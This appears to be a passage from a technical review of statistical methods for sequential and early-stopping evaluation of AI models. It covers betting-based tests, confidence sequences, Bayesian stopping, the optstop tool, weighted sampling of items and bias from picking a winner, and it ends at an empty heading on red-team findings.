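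Choosing pairs this way doesn't make the bets unfair, because the gambler still sets each stake before the vote. But the method assumes that the prompts are independent draws from one population. This may not hold on a public website, where programmers might submit most of the prompts on weekdays and other users most of them at the weekend. Choosing benchmark items based on earlier scores, as *CELEUS* does, requires a separate correction.

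SERPANT gives what *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) calls a partial ordering, which can leave some pairs unranked. Votes may also fail to produce a consistent ranking, because people may usually prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Benchmark averages can't form such a cycle, which is why Khosravi and Huo exclude votes from their method.

Early stopping is especially useful in robotics, where each trial can occupy a real machine. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of bet to compare two versions of a robot's control software on ten tasks. The data had 50 trials per version for each of five hardware tasks and 200 for each of five simulated ones.

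| Trials | Full dataset | Stopping early, success or failure only | Stopping early, partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 500 | 388 | 286 |
| Simulation | 2,000 | 1,488 | 598 |

Partial credit, which scored each attempt by the share of the task the robot completed, accounted for most of the savings in simulation, because two failed attempts can differ in how far they got. One task in each group still ended without a decision. The percentage saved also depends on how many trials the original researchers chose to run. If 100 simulated trials per version would have been enough for most tasks, a smaller fixed test would also have saved many trials.

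Snyder and colleagues also tested different ways of choosing the stake. On artificial success-or-failure data, their method needed an average of 118 trials per version to reach a decision, compared with 225 for a version of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas's method with the same error guarantee.

### When no comparison reaches the threshold

An anytime-valid test can run to the end without finding a winner. Gao's *Deadline-Valid Replay* compared four ways of getting answers from Qwen2.5 language models, such as answering at once or generating several candidates. It used stored responses to questions from four benchmarks and counted an answer only if it was correct and arrived before a deadline. Different methods led on different tasks and deadlines, but the highest wealth in any comparison was 3.675, well short of the 20 needed to declare a winner.

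That highest value came from a comparison in which the two methods got different results on only 3 of 120 prompts, too few for any staking plan to reach the threshold of 20. A gambler who stakes everything can at most double their money on each differing prompt, so three wins turn 1 into 8. Reaching 20 takes at least five wins in a row.

Correcting for every comparison in the study would raise the threshold to 1,440, and reaching it would take at least 11 straight wins. Gao's results don't show which method is better, or that the methods are equally good. A larger set of prompts might settle the question.

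### A false winner after eight items

Anytime-valid tests protect against repeated looks but not against a sorted queue. Suppose that on a 200-item benchmark, only model A is right on 20 items, only model B is right on another 20, and both get the same score on the remaining 160, so they are exactly tied. If the file lists A's 20 wins first and nobody shuffles it, the test can falsely declare A the winner within a few items.

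The gambler uses the fixed-benchmark formula with a stake of one half. After t − 1 straight wins, A's lead is t − 1 and the formula for the next factor simplifies to

1 + 50/(101 − t).

The first factor is 1.500, the second is 1.505, and they continue to rise slowly.

| Items scored | Wealth |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 5.2 |
| 6 | 12.0 |
| 7 | 18.4 |
| 8 | 28.3 |
| 16 | 1,018 |
| 20 | 6,775 |

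Wealth passes 20 on the eighth item, so the evaluator declares that A is better. This claim is false and permanent. Khosravi and Huo's mixture of five stakes reaches 20 only three items later.

The formula relies on the next item being equally likely to be any of the unseen ones. Before the second item, A leads by one and 199 items remain. If the models are tied and the order is random, the expected difference on the next item is −1/199. In the sorted file, the difference is certain to be +1, so the expected factor is 1.505 instead of 1, and the gambler can't lose during the first 20 items. Ville's inequality doesn't apply here because it requires a game that is fair or unfavorable to the gambler.

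In a random order, the chance that A wins all of the first eight items is about 1 in 440 million. The chance of a false claim at any point in the run, counting every possible path to 20, is at most 5% in a random order, but in file order the false claim occurs every time.

A stricter threshold only delays the mistake. To keep the error rate to 0.1%, the evaluator must wait until the gambler's wealth reaches 1,000, which happens on item 16. Looking only once, with an exact test planned for the eighth item, doesn't help either. By then A has won all eight items, which has a probability of 1 in 256 if each model is equally likely to win each item.

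### Using launch order with a confidence sequence

Results that arrive in completion order can mislead the gambler even when the benchmark is shuffled. In the earlier example, the agent solves 25% of 1,000 tasks, but about 62.5% of the first to finish are successes. Suppose the gambler bets against the claim that the agent solves at most 40% of tasks. Each success multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1.5625 and each failure multiplies it by 0.625, which are fair odds if the true rate is 40%. With 62.5% successes, the gambler's wealth reaches 20 after about 30 results, which arrive within the first minute. The evaluator would then wrongly conclude that the agent solves more than 40% of tasks.

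Using the results in launch order solves this problem too. With a confidence sequence, the evaluator can look at any time, including all the results from tasks launched before the first unfinished one.

An ordinary interval read at a set time would bring the bias back. With a confidence sequence, there is a 95% probability that all the intervals contain the target, so it doesn't matter what determines which one the evaluator sees. Slow tasks still hold up the results behind them, so in the example, the interval after 40 minutes would usually cover most of the range from 0 to 100%.

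When comparing two models with fixed stakes, the evaluator can avoid waiting for a slow task by temporarily giving it the score least favorable to the claim. To test whether A is better, they count the task as a failure for A and a success for B. This can only lower the gambler's wealth, so it can't cause a false claim, and the evaluator can recalculate when the real result arrives. The method works well if only a few tasks are slow. If a third of them are still running, the gambler will lose so many of these provisional bets that the evaluator is unlikely to find a winner.

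## Whether Bayesian stopping rules avoid the problem

Confidence sequences allow unlimited looks but give wider intervals. Many Bayesian statisticians think the extra width is unnecessary, because the number of looks doesn't change the evidence in the results.

A Bayesian evaluator starts with a prior, which gives the probability of each possible success rate before any results arrive. The likelihood is the probability of the observed results at each success rate. The evaluator multiplies the two and scales the product so that it adds up to 1, which gives the posterior. A 95% credible interval is a range that contains 95% of the posterior probability.

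### The argument for ignoring the stopping rule

Suppose a model gets seven of ten items right, and the tenth is one of the three it gets wrong. One evaluator had planned to run ten items, and another to stop at the third wrong answer. If the model's success rate is θ, the probability of this score is 120θ⁷(1 − θ)³ under the first plan and 36θ⁷(1 − θ)³ under the second, where the last answer has to be wrong. The constants 120 and 36 cancel when the posterior is normalized, so evaluators with the same prior reach the same posterior. An ordinary test of whether the success rate exceeds 50% would give them different p-values, 17% and 9%, because a p-value includes the probability of more extreme results that didn't occur, and the plan determines which results those are.

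The argument has two premises. One is the likelihood principle, which Tokdar, in *The Likelihood Principle*, states as the claim that all the evidence an observation provides about an unknown quantity lies in the likelihood. Berger, Wolpert and colleagues (1988), in *The Likelihood Principle*, defend it at book length. The other premise is that a stopping rule based only on results already seen adds nothing to the likelihood. If the run stops after n items, then

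P(results and stop | θ) = P(results | θ) × c(results),

where c is the probability that the rule stops at that point, given those results. Since c does not contain θ, it cancels like the 120 and the 36. The posterior therefore needs no correction for looking. *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (2018) proves this for the posterior odds between two hypotheses.

Leonard Savage, an early advocate of Bayesian statistics, rejected this conclusion at first. *Lectures on Statistics in Theory* (2018) quotes him as saying that when he first heard it in 1952, he thought it "a scandal" that a colleague could propose something "so patently wrong". He later found it hard to believe that anyone resisted it.

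### What the posterior promises

In a small example, half of 1,280 models have a success rate of 50% and the other half have a rate of 75%. The evaluator stops testing each model as soon as 75% is the more probable rate, or after three items.

| Results when the evaluator stops | Models with a 50% rate | Models with a 75% rate | Posterior probability of 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 320 | 480 | 60% |
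| Wrong, right, right | 80 | 90 | 53% |
| One right out of three | 160 | 60 | 27% |
| None right | 80 | 10 | 11% |

In every row, the posterior equals the actual share of 75% models, so it is calibrated even though the evaluator stopped when the score looked good. A model in the first row has a raw score of 100%, but the evaluator estimates its success rate at only 65%, which is the true average for that row.

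Critics object that calibration is an average over the prior. Among the models whose true rate is 50%, the evaluator ends up favouring 75% in 400 of 640 cases (62.5%), compared with 50% of cases if it had taken one planned look after three items. Stopping at a good moment has raised the error rate for these models, as it did for ordinary tests.

A Bayesian can reply that the evaluator doesn't know which models those are, and needs to know how far to believe the result. That is a fair answer for someone deciding about one model with a prior they trust. A regulator may still want a limit on how often an unsafe model passes, whatever anyone believed beforehand. *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026) reports that statisticians in medicine remain divided on this. Some adjust Bayesian stopping rules to meet a conventional error rate, either on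 principle or as a design choice, while others hold that the posterior keeps its meaning no matter how many times the data are checked.

The prior also has to be right. If only one model in ten has the 75% rate, a model that answers the first item correctly has a 14% probability of having that rate, but an evaluator who still assumes an even split will report a 60% probability. The stopping rule doesn't cause this mistake, since the same evaluator would make it after a single planned item. But stopping does increase the number of reports that wrongly favour 75% among the 1,152 weaker models, from 576 with a planned look after three items to 720.

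de Heide and Grünwald (2017), in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, found a worse effect with the standard priors that researchers often use for convenience. They simulated experiments that stopped when the posterior odds reached 10 to 1, or after 25 observations. When they drew the true effects from the prior, the odds were calibrated. When they fixed the effect at one plausible value, the odds were slightly off with a planned sample size and much too high, on average, in experiments that stopped early. Some standard priors even change with the stopping rule. Jeffreys' prior, a common default for success rates, is one of them, so the two evaluators with seven right answers out of ten could get different posteriors after all. de Heide and Grünwald conclude that only someone whose prior adequately represents their real beliefs can claim to handle optional stopping fully.

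Few evaluators have such a prior for a new model. Even with a good one, Bayesian stopping may not be the most efficient choice. *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (2026) compared methods for online product experiments and found that a group sequential design detected more real effects than Bayesian stopping with the best possible prior. The Bayesian method's main operational advantage was flexibility, and a well-calibrated prior also gave more accurate estimates. A prior based on poorly matched past experiments made the estimates less accurate than uncorrected ones from the group sequential design.

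Much of the trouble comes from stopping as soon as the verdict looks clear. In *Precision and Decisiveness as Goals*, Kazin (2026) simulated tosses of a fair coin and counted any rate from 45% to 55% as fair. Stopping once the 95% credible interval lay entirely inside or outside that range wrongly rejected the coin in about 6% of runs. Stopping when the interval was 8 percentage points wide, after roughly 600 tosses, never rejected it but left 62% of runs undecided. Requiring both a narrow interval and a verdict cut the undecided share to 2% and added about 5% to the number of tosses in the median run.

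It is unsurprising that there were no false rejections, because with an interval that narrow, a false rejection would require an observed rate about 9 points from 50%, which is more than four standard errors. Still, the comparison supports rules that wait for precision.

### Arrival order as missing data

None of this helps if results arrive in a biased order. The second premise requires that a result's availability depend only on scores already seen, which is false when an agent takes longer on tasks it fails.

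Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, set out when an analyst may ignore the process that makes data missing. For an interim number, the missing data are the results that haven't arrived. Let Z be the scores on all the items, M the record of which scores have arrived, θ the success rate, and ψ whatever governs arrival. The full model is

P(Z, M | θ, ψ) = P(Z | θ) × P(M | Z, ψ).

Under the definitions in *Block-Conditional Missing at Random Models for Missing Data* (2011), results are missing at random if M depends on Z only through the observed scores, and missing not at random if M depends on the unseen ones. When results are missing at random, the arrival term does not involve the unseen scores, so it is a constant factor when the analyst averages over them. The arrival process is then ignorable, provided that θ and ψ are distinct, meaning that the value of one does not restrict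 the other. A Bayesian also needs independent priors for the two, as *Asymptotics of Nonparametric Estimation under general non-monotone MAR missingness* (2026) notes.

When an evaluator stops early because of the scores seen so far, the remaining scores are a simple case of data missing at random. Farewell, Daniel and Seaman build their account of missing data on this case, in which someone stops observing a sequence partway through (*Missing at random*, 2021).

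Rubin's conditions also explain why the two schools disagree about looking at results early. Conventional error rates need a further condition, that the data are "observed at random", which roughly means that the pattern of missing results doesn't depend on the observed scores either. An evaluator who stops because the score is high breaks this condition, but the results are still missing at random. The stopping rule therefore has to be accounted for when calculating the error rate, but not when calculating the posterior.

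Completion order breaks the condition that both schools need. In the earlier agent example, the true success rate is 25%. After 40 minutes, 245 runs have succeeded, 413 have failed and 342 are pending. An evaluator who starts with a uniform prior and ignores the pending runs gets a 95% credible interval of about 34% to 41%. This interval excludes the true rate, and it is the same however many times the evaluator has looked at the data.

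The correct likelihood includes the pending runs. Reia and Fontanari give the probability that a run is still unfinished at time t as

b e^(−t/τ₁) + (1 − b) e^(−t/τ₀),

where b is the success rate and τ₁ and τ₀ are the average durations of successes and failures, here 10 and 50 minutes. At 40 minutes this is 0.018b + 0.449(1 − b), so a pending run is much more likely to be a failure. Multiplying the likelihood by this term once for each of the 342 pending runs moves its peak to 25% and gives an interval of about 22% to 28%.

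Like the weighting of finished runs, that correction depends on assumptions about how long runs take. Without them, the estimated success rate among the pending runs comes entirely from the prior. An evaluator who considers every such rate equally likely would expect a final score of about 42%, with anything from 25% to 58% plausible. Starting 100 times as many runs would leave that range almost unchanged, because the same share would be pending. The prior therefore keeps its full influence until the slow runs finish, whereas priors normally matter less as data accumulate.

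A sorted queue causes a slightly different error. An item's position in the file decides when it runs, whatever its score would be, so the missing results are formally ignorable. The error arises if P(Z | θ), the model of the scores, treats easy and hard items as interchangeable. Adding difficulty to the model removes that error, but if no hard items have run, the estimate for them still comes from the prior or from assumptions about how success falls with difficulty.

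### How optstop decides when to stop

AISI's optstop applies Bayesian stopping to AI evaluations. It decides when to stop based on how precise the estimate is, rather than whether the result is favourable. The evaluator divides the evaluation into groups, such as one model on one task, and plans several repetitions of each item. The tool can stop repeating a single item or end a whole group.

For right-or-wrong scores, Pilditch gives each item i its own success probability:

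θᵢ = logistic(μ + σzᵢ),

where the logistic function converts any number into a probability, μ is the group's general level, σ is the spread between items, and zᵢ is the item's position within that spread. The model estimates all of these together. An item with few repetitions borrows information from the others, so its estimate moves towards the group average. The group's score is the average of the θᵢ. Rubric scores have a related model that tracks the most common score, with a separate check on how widely the scores are spread, and continuous scores have one based on item averages.

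The main stopping rule stops a group once the 97% credible interval for its score is as narrow as a set target. A target of 0.05 means the score is known to within about 2.5 percentage points either way. A second rule, stabilisation, stops a group when more data hardly narrow the interval. It fits a line to recent interval widths and requires a slope close to zero, with no sign that the narrowing is speeding up.

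A narrow interval near zero can be misleading, because a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts will usually fail many times first. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop multiplies the interval width by five before comparing it with the target, so a target of 5 points effectively becomes 1 point. It also makes the slope requirement for stabilisation five times stricter.

Pilditch says the tool requires that observations within a group be exchangeable and that items run in random order. If a task mixes easy and hard items, he recommends splitting it into groups by difficulty.

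He uses the likelihood argument to justify stopping at any time, but notes that it doesn't strictly cover decisions to stop repeating an individual item, because the prior for that item depends on the item's own results. He expects this dependence to have a negligible effect by the time the item's interval is narrow enough to stop.

### What the validation tests

The main experiment ran nine evaluations, combining three types of score with three levels of performance. In the three right-or-wrong tests, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored about 5% on MATH Level 5, and GPT-4o scored about 50% on GPQA Diamond and about 83% on MMLU. The other six used a writing benchmark with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and varied the quality by limiting answers to 50, 500 or 5,000 tokens. Each evaluation had about 200 items with ten repetitions. Every planned trial ran, while optstop recorded where it would have stopped.

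It would have saved between 57% and 97% of the trials. Savings averaged 95% for continuous scores, 75% for rubric scores and 73% for right-or-wrong scores, which carry less information per trial.

The close match between early and full scores is weak evidence that item order doesn't matter. In five of the nine evaluations, every item had run at least once before the stopping point, so the early score was missing only repetitions. All nine also used one fixed order. Pilditch regards this as representative because users would run the same order, but it doesn't show that early scores would be reliable on a different benchmark sorted by difficulty.

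He also replayed each evaluation 15 times with shuffled items. For right-or-wrong and continuous scores, the credible interval at the stopping point contained the full-run estimate in all 90 replays. For rubric scores it did in only 13 of 45, mainly because the interval describes the most common score and Pilditch compared it with the mean. Savings for rubric scores rose to about 96% or 97% in every case after shuffling, so the order had affected when those evaluations stopped.

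#### Completion order

The main tests used short questions and stored results, and did not cover slow agents whose running time depends on whether they succeed. In live use, AISI's early-stopping interface for Inspect passes each score to the stopping tool when the item completes. The tool therefore receives results in completion order even if the evaluator has shuffled the queue.

Suppose the agent from the earlier example has 10,000 planned runs, with 1,000 in progress at any time. If the evaluator treats the runs as independent, the 97% interval becomes narrower than 5 points after about an hour. By then about 1,740 runs have finished, and the precision rule stops the evaluation with an estimate of 36% instead of 25%.

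The interface skips only items that haven't started. One of Pilditch's live tests ended at trial 259, although the stopping point in a comparable complete run was 247. He attributes the difference to trials already in progress. If the evaluator in the agent example lets the 1,000 runs in progress finish and includes them, the expected score returns to about 25%. The evaluator should report that score instead of the estimate that triggered the stop.

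#### Rare successes

The lowest success rate in the main experiment was about 5%, so the extra caution below 1% never applied. Pilditch tested it separately on synthetic data with a success rate of 0.65%. Without the extra caution, optstop stopped after 120 trials with an estimate of 2.7%. With it, the run continued to 910 trials and the estimate fell to 0.8%.

That test applied the extra caution to estimates below 10%, whereas the default threshold is 1%. Because 2.7% is above the default, a user with standard settings might still have stopped at 120 trials. Even 910 trials may be too few to detect a very rare success. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts has a 40% chance of showing no success in 910 trials, compared with 14% in all 2,000. Where one success would change a safety decision, the evaluator should fix a minimum number of attempts in advance.

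#### False claims

A small average difference from the full score doesn't show how often optstop's users would make false claims. Pilditch checked that early stopping preserved the ranking of the three token limits, but those scores were far apart. He did not test how often two equally good models would appear to differ.

In a separate simulation without early stopping, the model's 94% credible intervals contained the true population success rate only about 80% of the time. Pilditch attributes this partly to limited data and partly to the indirect link between the intervals and the population rate. The indirect link alone seems enough to explain it, because the intervals describe the average over the items that ran and ignore the chance variation in which items those were. In this simulation, that variation was as large as the error in estimating the average, and an interval that allows for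 only one of the two should contain the population rate about 82% of the time.

An evaluator who needs a guaranteed limit on false claims can let optstop decide when to stop and base the claim on a confidence sequence. The confidence sequence uses one score per item, taken in the order the items were launched, which is shuffled beforehand.

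## Choosing items on purpose and correcting for it

In a shuffled queue, every remaining item has the same chance of coming next. Evaluators sometimes want to spend more of their budget on hard items or on questions whose outcome they can't predict. This biases the plain running average, but they can correct the bias exactly if they set and record each item's chance of selection.

### Weighting by selection probability

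In the earlier benchmark, a model gets 90% of an easy block and 50% of a hard block. The easy block makes up 40% of the target and the hard block 60%, so the full score is 66%. If the evaluator tosses a fair coin before each item to choose a block, then picks a random item from it, allowing repeats, the running average settles at 70%, because half the results come from easy items instead of 40%.

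To correct this, the evaluator multiplies each item's score y by its block's share of the target, w, divided by the block's selection probability, π:

z = (w/π) × y

Scores on easy items are multiplied by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 and scores on hard items by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2. The expected weighted score is

0.5 × 0.8 × 90% + 0.5 × 1.2 × 50% = 66%.

With any number of blocks, if block j has mean score μⱼ, the expected value is

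Σ πⱼ × (wⱼ/πⱼ) × μⱼ = Σ wⱼμⱼ,

which is the target. The selection probabilities cancel. Hait (2026), in *Target-Aware Sequential Inference*, shows that they may also change from item to item, as long as they depend only on earlier results. Suppose the evaluator decides after 100 items to take 90% of the rest from the hard block. The weights change to 0.67 for hard items and 4 for easy ones, and each new weighted score still has an expected value of 66%.

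The evaluator must fix the probabilities before seeing the item's score, and every block in the target needs some chance of selection. If an item has no chance of running, for instance because an early-stopping tool always skips it, no weight can correct for that. Someone who picks items that look interesting usually can't say what the probabilities were, so they can't apply this correction.

A simpler approach is to average each block separately, then weight the two averages 40% and 60%. The evaluator doesn't need to know the probabilities for this to work if they fix the number of items from each block in advance. But if they stop sampling a block because its early scores look good, that block's average will be too high.

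Weighting doesn't correct for stopping when the score happens to look good either, so an evaluator who wants to be able to stop at any time should build a confidence sequence from the weighted scores.

### What large weights cost

A block that rarely comes up gets a large weight, so a few results can dominate the estimate. For right-or-wrong scores, the variance of one weighted score is

Σ wⱼ²μⱼ/πⱼ − m²,

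where m is the target, here 0.66. A small π in the denominator makes this large.

| Share of draws from the hard block | Weight of an easy item | Weight of a hard item | Standard error after 1,000 draws (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 0.80 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 20% | 0.50 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| 5% | 0.42 | 12.0 | 5.8 |
| 1% | 0.40 | 60.0 | 13.3 |

In the last row, each draw has a 1% chance of picking a hard item, so about 37% of runs have no hard items in the first 100 draws. The weighted score in those runs is about 36%, and the usual standard error, calculated from the scatter of the results, is only about 1.2 points. The estimate is unbiased over all possible runs, but in those runs it is 30 points too low and looks precise.

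Capping the weights reduces the variance but brings back bias. If the evaluator takes 5% of draws from the hard block and caps that block's weight at 5 instead of using the full 12, the expected score falls from 66% to 48.5%.

Moderate weights can raise or lower the number of items an evaluation needs. Hait compared sampling in the target's proportions, where every weight is 1, with sampling in proportions chosen to minimize variance. In a simulation with four groups of items, the median number needed to distinguish two systems fell from 965 with the target's proportions to 765 with the variance-minimizing ones. On real benchmark data, it rose from 305 to 405. The confidence sequence in these tests also depended on the largest possible weighted score, so reducing the variance didn't always make it narrower. Sampling in the target's proportions is a sensible default when they are known and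 easy to sample from.

### Pooled and per-group guarantees

Evaluators often want a score for each subject as well as an overall score. Guaranteeing that all of these scores are accurate at once can require far more data than guaranteeing the overall score alone.

Hait measured the difference with PromptEval, a public dataset of 15 models' answers to the 14,042 questions in MMLU under 100 prompt templates. He compared the two highest-scoring models, Llama-3-70B-Instruct and Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, which were about 10 points apart. Each draw gave both models the same question with the same template. He repeated the comparison for three targets: equal weight for each of the 57 subjects, weights proportional to the number of questions, and extra weight for science and mathematics.

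Establishing which model was better took a median of 305 draws under each target with one confidence sequence for the overall difference. With a separate confidence sequence for each subject, it took a median of 23,985 to 30,385 draws, even with the best way of dividing them among subjects.

The method needs extra draws partly because it divides the 5% error allowance among 57 subjects, which leaves less than 0.1% for each. It also averages the widths of the subject intervals, as if all 57 estimates could be wrong in the same direction at once, whereas errors in a pooled average partly cancel. If the subjects are equally weighted and equally noisy, each interval uses 1/57 of the data and is at least √57, or about 7.5, times as wide as the pooled one. Matching the pooled width then takes at least 57 times as many draws.

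Hait notes that this is a conservative way to get an overall result, and that sharper methods exist for evaluators who sample by subject but need only one overall guarantee. Separate guarantees are still worthwhile if the evaluator has to report a result for each subject or wants to change the subject weights after seeing the results.

An evaluator with a few possible targets in mind can draw one sample that serves all of them. Hait ran all three targets on one stream of questions, drawing each subject in proportion to its largest share under any target. Simultaneous intervals for the three overall differences settled the comparison after a median of 445 draws. Showing only that Llama was ahead under every target took 285. That claim doesn't require splitting the error allowance across the three tests, because if it is false, Llama fails to lead under at least one target, and the test for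 that target has at most a 5% chance of wrongly passing.

### Using earlier models to choose questions

Results from earlier models can help an evaluator predict which questions a new model will get right, and so which ones are worth running. Several methods combine these predictions with a correction for their errors. Suppose a benchmark has N questions and the evaluator has a predicted score p for each. After drawing one question with probability π and scoring the answer as y, the estimate of the full score is

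average of all N predictions + (y − p)/(Nπ).

For example, suppose a benchmark of 1,000 questions has an average prediction of 60%. The evaluator draws a question with a prediction of 70% and a selection probability of 0.002, twice what it would be under uniform sampling. A correct answer gives an estimate of 60% + 30%/2 = 75%, and a wrong answer gives 60% − 70%/2 = 25%. Each estimate is very rough, so the evaluator averages many of them.

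Poor predictions make the estimate noisier but don't bias it. When we average the correction over all the questions that might come up, π cancels again and leaves the average difference between the true scores and the predictions. Adding this to the average prediction gives the average true score.

*Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (Wu, Nair and Candès, 2026) uses this formula in a method called Factorized Active Querying. The method represents each model by a list of numbers for its abilities and each question by a corresponding list for the abilities it requires. The predicted chance of a correct answer is higher when the two lists match more closely. Early in the run, the method favors questions that reveal the new model's abilities. Later it favors questions with predictions near 50%, where the result is hardest to guess. Every question keeps a minimum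 chance of selection, which prevents extreme weights.

They tested it on 4,400 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, using the older half to predict results for the newer half. With complete results for the older models, the method gave intervals as narrow as uniform sampling would with four to five times as many questions. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, 1,500 questions gave intervals about as narrow as 7,500 uniformly sampled ones. Its advantage over the strongest alternative, which could also use earlier results, was a factor of 1.8 to 2.4. When the target benchmark had no earlier results, they transferred what they had learned from another benchmark, and the gain over uniform sampling was at most a factor of 1.32.

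The intervals are approximate and become accurate as the number of questions grows. They apply to a budget fixed in advance, so they don't account for checking the results repeatedly. The method must also be able to draw the same question more than once. When Wu and colleagues removed questions that had already come up, the true selection probabilities no longer matched those in the formula, and at moderate to large budgets the intervals missed the true score much too often.

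#### Stopping at any time

Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, use the same kind of predictions to build confidence sequences, which let the evaluator stop at any time. They found that uniform sampling was often competitive with more elaborate ways of choosing questions. In one simulation with 500 questions, the betting method did much worse with their adaptive selection rule than with uniform sampling, even though the rule was given the true chance of success on every question.

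This happens because the gambler must be able to survive the most extreme possible result. If a question has a very small selection probability, its answer would move the estimate a long way, so the gambler has to bet cautiously on every draw in case that question comes up. In the test of a 50% success rate, the largest safe bet is 0.67 under uniform sampling, but it drops to 0.095 if the least likely question has a tenth of its uniform probability. Hsu and Shekhar also found that the intervals narrowed more slowly when the new model differed from the earlier ones.

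#### Saving on labels

*CELEUS* also supports stopping at any time, but it saves on scoring rather than model calls. The new model first answers every question in the pool, and each answer gets a provisional score, for instance from a method that uses a smaller model. The evaluator then properly judges only some of the answers, favoring those whose provisional scores are likely to be wrong. No answer is judged twice, and real scores replace provisional ones as they come in. Each remaining answer has at least 40% of the selection probability it would have under uniform sampling.

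The table shows the median number of judgments needed for a 95% interval 5 points wide. "Uniform, improved formula" also picks answers at random but uses the scores already known.

| Benchmark | Pool | Uniform, standard betting method | Uniform, improved formula | *CELEUS* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 68,221 | 6,889 | 3,844 | 3,156 |
| MMLU | 115,700 | 8,144 | 5,110 | 3,242 |
| AG News (topics) | 127,600 | 15,336 | 8,298 | 5,840 |

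The reported saving is 54% to 62%, but much of that comes from the improved formula. Provisional scores and deliberate selection together save a further 18% to 37%. Leaving out the weights would have biased the estimates by about 1 point on SST-2 and MMLU and 2 points on AG News.

These pools are also much larger than most benchmarks. The intervals describe a wider population, so they include an allowance for the pool being only a sample of it. This allowance is about 0.4 points on either side for the MMLU pool. For a pool of 1,000 questions it would be 4.7 points on either side, so the interval could never narrow to a total width of 5 points, no matter how many answers the evaluator judged.

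*CELEUS* also shows that an interval can miss the true score too often when it doesn't allow for how selection depends on the data. An earlier method, Cer-Eval, divides the questions into groups using the scores it has already collected, then calculates its interval as if the groups had been fixed from the start. In a simulation designed to expose this problem, Cer-Eval's 95% interval missed the true score 16% of the time when the evaluation stopped, compared with 2% for *CELEUS*.

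#### Choosing which models answer

Choosing questions separately for each model means the models no longer answer the same questions. Ling and colleagues point out that this makes direct comparison harder. An alternative is to keep the questions in random order and choose which models answer each question.

Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Model Evaluation with Selective Queries*, do this to find the best few models in a group. Their method sends each new question mainly to models whose place in the top group is still in doubt, and compares their scores on that question. It picks the models before any of them answers, so their scores on the question can't influence which models are picked. In tests with 15 models on six benchmarks, it found the top five with 35.5% to 38.4% fewer model calls than Khosravi and Huo's method, even when that method dropped models once their status was settled.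 One advantage is that a model can return if its place comes into doubt again.

### Adjusting with a reference model

Often nobody knows the selection probabilities, such as when an evaluator has results from the first part of a file that someone sorted years ago. If an earlier model has already completed the benchmark, its results show how easy the finished items were.

Suppose this reference model scores 60% overall and 72% on the finished items. By its results, those items are 12 points easier than the whole benchmark. The new model scores 78% on them, so its adjusted score is

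78% − (72% − 60%) = 66%.

This assumes that the new model's lead on the full benchmark is the same 6 points as on the finished items. The same kind of assumption made the earlier forecast for model B 12 points too low.

If 40% of the items have finished, the reference model must have scored 52% on the rest. The adjustment therefore assumes the new model will get 58% of them. If it actually gets 68%, its full score will be 72% and the adjusted score is 6 points too low. An underestimate like this is plausible for a much stronger model, because there is little room to outscore the reference model on easy items.

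The evaluator could assume a constant ratio of odds instead of a constant lead in points. In this example, that gives about 67%. Trying both assumptions takes little extra work and shows how much the answer depends on the choice, but the two estimates can agree and both be wrong.

The adjustment also doesn't work for results in completion order if the new model's own successes finish first. Suppose that in the earlier agent example, all tasks are equally hard and both models solve 25% of them. After 40 minutes, the new model scores 37% on its finished runs. The reference model scores about 25% on those same tasks, so the adjustment changes nothing and the estimate remains 12 points too high.

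Using many earlier models gives a better measure of each item's difficulty. *Learning More from Less* (2026) runs a new model on a small set of items and fits a line relating its results to the share of earlier models that got each item right. The line then predicts the new model's scores on the remaining items. A constant lead means a slope of 1, whereas a fitted slope lets the lead vary with difficulty. But if only easy items have finished, the evaluator has to extend the line to difficulties the data don't cover.

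### Predicting the strongest models

Predictions based on earlier models' results tend to be least useful when the new model is better than all of them. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) used 19 benchmarks to test 11 ways of predicting a full benchmark score from a small set of items. The methods worked best when the new model was similar to earlier ones. Their accuracy fell sharply when it scored higher than all the earlier models, and none of the existing methods consistently beat the average of a random sample.

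*Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) found the same pattern when it trained prediction methods on weaker models and tested them on the top 30% of models, using a tenth of the questions. Every method without a correction based on selection probabilities did worse than the average of a random sample, both at estimating scores and ranking the models.

Part of the explanation may be the questions that no earlier model could answer. Because every earlier model failed all of them, the earlier results can't show which ones a stronger model will solve. A method whose data on these questions contains only failures will tend to predict more failures.

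Zhang and colleagues consistently beat the random-sample average with a new method inspired by the prediction-plus-correction approach, though the gains were generally modest. This fits the results for Factorized Active Querying, whose intervals contained the true score about as often for strong models as for weak ones. A poor prediction widens the interval when the selection probabilities are known, but otherwise its error directly affects the score.

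For a model that may be the best so far, the safest plan is therefore to draw items at random or with known probabilities, and to use earlier results only with a correction. The evaluator shouldn't count on the large savings reported for models that resemble their predecessors.

### Picking a winner with the same items

Correct weights don't remove the bias that comes from choosing the highest score. Suppose ten models all have a true score of 66% on the two-block target, and the evaluator tests each on 1,000 items, half from each block. Each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points. If the models' errors are independent, the highest of the ten scores will be about 2.2 points too high on average, even though each model's own estimate is unbiased.

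Large weights make this worse because they make the scores noisier. If only 5% of the items come from the hard block, the winner's score is about 9 points too high on average. Giving all the models the same items usually makes their errors more alike, which reduces the bias but doesn't remove it.

The evaluator can avoid this by choosing the winner on one set of items and measuring its score on another. In this example, the second score would average 66%. Simultaneous intervals for all ten models would also account for picking the winner. But as Hait points out, such intervals only cover the options listed in advance. If a team has already tried many prompts, metrics or target weights on the same items and kept whichever gave the best result, it needs fresh items to find out how good the winner is.

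## Red-team findings as they come in

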